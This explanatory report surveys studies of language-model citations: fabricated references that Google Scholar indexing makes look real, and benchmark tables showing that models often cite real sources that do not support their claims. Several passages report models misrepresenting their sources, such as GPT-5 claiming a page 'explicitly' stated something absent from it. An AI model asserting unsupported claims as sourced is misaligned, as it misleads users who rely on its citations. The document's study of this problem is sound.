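The test covered a single condition and used the free versions available in April 2025, but the results weren't published until July 2026. It found no fabrications among 47 references, but the true rate could still be about 6%, or higher because the references came from only ten answers. Kang and colleagues didn't examine how OpenEvidence writes its references, so the result is consistent with the design Tay describes but doesn't test it. Despite its accurate references, OpenEvidence received five of the nine most serious safety warnings from the specialists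 who reviewed the answers.

### Fakes that a search confirms

Looking up a reference works as a check only if finding it is good evidence that the work exists. A Google Scholar entry is weaker evidence, because some entries come only from other papers' reference lists. Google Scholar labels these entries as citations, usually with no link to any text.

These entries have a legitimate use, because many real works are available only in print or on sites that Google Scholar can't read. Tay's blog posts have them. But a fake work can get one too, along with a growing citation count. Information Matters points out that many researchers assume a paper listed in Google Scholar exists.

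Tay examined a fake paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar and was credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, two researchers who have published on related topics. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the chatbot searched the web and told him the paper existed. Its source was a page from another journal that merely cited the fake. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

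A language model may not have invented this reference. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, though Tay warns that they come from very poor sources and the dates may be wrong. People have long copied references without opening the works, which can spread mistakes in the same way.

*HalluCitation Matters* documents another Google Scholar entry, for a paper supposedly presented at ACL 2024. The researchers found no such paper by the listed authors and no other with a similar title. They point out that an author who copies a reference from an entry like this can introduce a fake citation unintentionally.

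Indexes can also attach a bad reference to a real person or work. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. According to Naddaf and Quill, he didn't recognise the title of the cited work, which resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021. If an index links such a reference to the real preprint, the preprint gains a false citation and the reference appears genuine.

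The audits can also miss such fakes. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues set a threshold of three citations for accepting a Google Scholar entry without a document, which the Williamson and Piattoeva fake would have passed easily. The *Lancet* audit also searched Google Scholar, according to CIDRAP, so it may have missed similar fakes.

The supply of fabricated references that could enter indexes is clearly growing. The large audits found a rise, and *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Zhao and colleagues also report that Google Scholar entries based only on citations have increased since 2024, but real works get such entries too, so the increase doesn't measure the number of fakes. The problem is probably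 growing, but no one seems to have measured how many indexed works don't exist, or how often a search wrongly confirms one.

Future models might also learn these fakes in training, as Xu and colleagues warn. Tay doubts that this happens much, because any one fake is a tiny part of the training data. Niimi's results support Tay's view, since GPT-4.1 recalled real papers markedly better only once they had about 90 citations, twice as many as the Williamson and Piattoeva fake had. Search is the more immediate risk, because a single page citing a fake can be enough to mislead a model that searches.

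The choice of sources can partly protect a checker from fake entries. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex appear to show only references that they can match to a work in their records, so a citation alone doesn't create an entry. But they also lack some real works, including obscure ones that only Google Scholar lists. If fakes make Google Scholar less reliable, a checker that uses it will accept more fakes, while one that doesn't will wrongly flag more of those works.

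## Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference copied from a database can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. It passes every check that the source exists, and a reader who follows the link finds a real paper, often on the right topic, and won't notice anything wrong without reading it.

### Checking one claim

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and got every detail of the reference right. But according to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

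To find this error, a checker first has to separate the claims in the sentence. The model also described the questions as challenging and fact-seeking, and Fan and colleagues don't object to either description. A checker that judges the whole sentence at once may accept it because most of it is right. If an answer lists its sources at the end, the checker also has to match each source to its claim.

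Next, the checker needs the full text, because an abstract may leave out a rule about how the questions were chosen. An earlier checker, SAFE, reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns. It rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the extracts showed only that the cited review covered the general subject. Fan and colleagues' checker opened the review and found the supporting passage. Missing text like this explained about half of the cases in which their checker was right and SAFE was wrong.

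The checker then has to find the relevant passage. Fan and colleagues' program cuts the source into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. If the rule about unchanging answers isn't in those blocks, the program compares the claim with only a general description of SimpleQA, which seems to fit it.

Finally, the checker compares the passage with the claim. In the SimpleQA example, the passage contradicts the claim, but many cases are less clear. One model cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck to support the advice that teachers treat struggle as part of learning and ask students questions such as "What principle applies here?" The book supports the advice but doesn't contain the sample questions. The program rejected the claim, but the human annotators accepted it.

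Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes per claim. CiteTracer takes about two seconds to decide whether a reference is real.

### How often models do this

Fan and colleagues asked models from six developers about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. An automated checker running on GPT-5-mini judged up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source didn't fully support it. This table shows the share of claims that failed when the models had no search tool and, for the GPT models, little or no reasoning.

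| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |

Larger models failed less often in nearly every comparison, and GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5. Failure rates were high partly because one unsupported detail was enough to fail a claim. Half of the research questions also came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and models are poor at recalling such papers.

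Fan and colleagues separate bad references from unsupported content for only two models, and only on the research questions. When a reference is bad, their checker usually fails the content too, so the two published rates overlap. The table below subtracts the bad references from all failures to remove this overlap. GPT-5.2 had reasoning switched on.

| Model | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
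|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also halved Opus 4.5's unsupported claims but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have cited many papers after seeing only an extract.

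The checker rejects references for small mistakes, such as a page range that ended at 644 instead of 645. Some of the bad references in the table are therefore real works, and some of those works probably didn't support the claim either. This means the table probably undercounts unsupported claims, especially in the rows without search, so search may have reduced them by more than the table shows.

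Medical answers show a similar pattern. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a question from each of 1,200 web pages, taken from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered the questions with links to their sources. The researchers' program, SourceCheckup, then used GPT-4 to split each answer into statements and compare every statement with every source in the answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it.

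| Model | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Nearly every link from GPT-4 with search opened, but 31% of its statements still had no support, partly because it gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. Only 4% of its working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44–68% for the models without search. Its main fault seems to have been adding statements that its sources didn't contain.

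The cited sources fully supported close to 80% of the answers from GPT-4 with search when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page, but only around 30% when it came from Reddit. Reddit questions are more open-ended and often take several sources to answer.

Three doctors checked 284 of the program's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with search that the program had marked as unsupported, and they agreed with the program on 105, so the high rates of unsupported statements aren't mainly false alarms.

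### A larger share or a larger number?

When GPT-5.2 gained a search tool, the share of its failures that were unsupported claims rose from 63% to 88%, but only because it gave fewer bad references. Unsupported claims fell from 47 to 46 per 100 claims. For Opus 4.5, the share rose from 54% to 76% while the number of unsupported claims halved.

A model could still cite a real paper that doesn't support a claim where it would once have invented a paper. This may have happened with some of GPT-5.2's claims, but the totals don't show a net shift from fabrication to misuse of real sources. Bad references fell by 22 per 100 claims, and claims that passed both checks rose by 23.

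The effect of a newer model is separate from the effect of adding search, and estimating it takes some guesswork. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues count 223 incorrect references for GPT-5 and 152 for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning. If GPT-5.2's 152 correspond to its rate of 28.1%, GPT-5's 223 correspond to about 41%. Since 87.3% of GPT-5's claims failed overall, about 46% had a correct reference that didn't support them, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2. On this estimate, incorrect references fell by about a third, while the share of claims with correct references but no support stayed about level.

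Without reasoning, the same calculation gives a rise in unsupported claims from about 36% to 49%. The method is rough, since it predicts a bad-reference rate of 47% for Opus 4.5, but the actual rate is 38.6%. The estimates do not show unsupported claims becoming rarer from one generation to the next, but they are too weak to establish a rise.

The medical results also suggest little change. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions. About 30% of statements by GPT-4o with search were unsupported, almost the same as for GPT-4 with search a year earlier, though the set of questions had changed.

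The number of failures can also rise because models cite more. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references when set to reason briefly and 1,073 when set to reason at length. Its failure rate was nearly the same (46.2% and 44.8%), so the longer reasoning probably produced more failures in total.

### How well models check support

*Is this Citation on Point?*, by Apurv Verma of Bloomberg, tests only the final judgment. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. In some of them, he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or with another case cited nearby, or changed the citation to a different page of the same case. He gave models the passage and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and asked whether the citation was on point.

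All the models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases and 74–93% of the cases cited nearby. Wrong pages were much harder to catch. This table shows six of the 14 configurations.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
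| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 11.9% | 82.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but only because it flagged so much. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives a rough measure of skill, on which a checker that flags at random scores zero. On the opinions, GPT-4o scores 26 points, GPT-5 44 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning 47. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 46 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45. All four newer checkers are clearly better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show little or no improvement over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

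The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In one case, a court had quoted "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the cited page to one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something it did not.

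A text search would have exposed many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the page.

Verma then told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. GPT-5's detection rate on opinions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but its false-positive rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. If 100 of 1,000 citations had the wrong page, GPT-5 would find 13 more of them and raise 48 more false alarms.

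Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Citing the wrong page is also less serious than most misuse of a source, since the right page of the same case may support the claim. GPT-5 caught 83% of the misrepresented holdings in LePhantomCite, which are closer to what models write.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models recognize when a source doesn't address a point. It used decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 short descriptions of those decisions, of the kind lawyers add in brackets after a citation ("holding that..."). A quarter of the descriptions were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something the decision didn't contain. Seven models read the full decision and classified each description.

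On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradictions and 15.4% of the additions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the fewest additions (3.7%) and Llama 3.3 70B the most (48.8%). The hardest additions named a precedent that the decision never cites, and the models classified only 72% of these correctly. A text search for the precedent's name would help here too.

Gemini 3 Flash's score may be inflated, because the model apparently also wrote the descriptions. Demir and Canbaz don't report having people check the labels. But all seven models show the gap between contradictions and additions, which matters because invented details are common in real answers. A model that checks citations would catch the SimpleQA error more easily than an extra detail that the source doesn't mention.

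Only eight descriptions fooled all seven models, so a second model would often catch what the first one missed.

### How often people do it

People misstated their sources long before chatbots existed. The reviews that Topaz and his colleagues cite found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, though an error in a reference isn't always a misstatement of what the source says. A fair comparison of people and models would need the same checker run on both, but Fan and colleagues tested only models.

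Verma's results give a rough upper limit on the share of citations in legal writing that are wrong. He assumed that every citation he left unaltered was right, so if a model flagged a genuine mistake by a judge or lawyer, it counted as a false alarm. In opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4.1% of the unaltered citations and caught 36.5% of the planted wrong pages. If all those flags were correct, and human mistakes were as easy to catch as the planted ones, about 11% of the citations in opinions would be wrong. The same calculation for briefs gives 10%. The true rates are probably lower, since some of the flags must be false alarms.

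In *HALLUHARD*, 26–46% of GPT-5.2's claims about legal cases failed without search, depending on how much it reasoned. These failures include bad references and claims with a single unsupported detail, so the figure exaggerates the gap between models and judges or practising lawyers. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that models cite cases less reliably.

### Access, length and what counts as support

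A checker can't tell whether a source supports a claim if it can't open the source. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 test, only 3–7% of working links led to sites with a paywall, because the models mostly cited free health websites. Someone checking a journal manuscript would run into far more paywalls. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with search because their checker couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

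Long sources are less of an obstacle for programs than for people. Wu and colleagues excluded sources longer than GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, but these made up about 1% of the pages they downloaded. Programs that read only selected parts of a source can handle longer ones, but they may miss the relevant passage.

Disagreement about what counts as support is harder to remove. Fan and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 7.5% of claims, mainly because one wanted the source to contain the claim's specific terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words. In Demir and Canbaz's test, one description referred to a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gives only the statute's number, so Demir and Canbaz labelled the description unsupported, but most of the models accepted it. Many lawyers would probably accept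 it too, because the statute defines that offence.

A source can also support a claim and still be a poor basis for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question that depends on the study's design, how recent it is and which patients it covered. It adds that many readers lack the time, database access or expertise to check.

Requiring models to quote the passage they rely on would make checking faster. Software could confirm that the words are in the source, and a person would only have to judge one passage. But a genuine quotation can still mislead, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed, so the person would sometimes have to read the surrounding text too.
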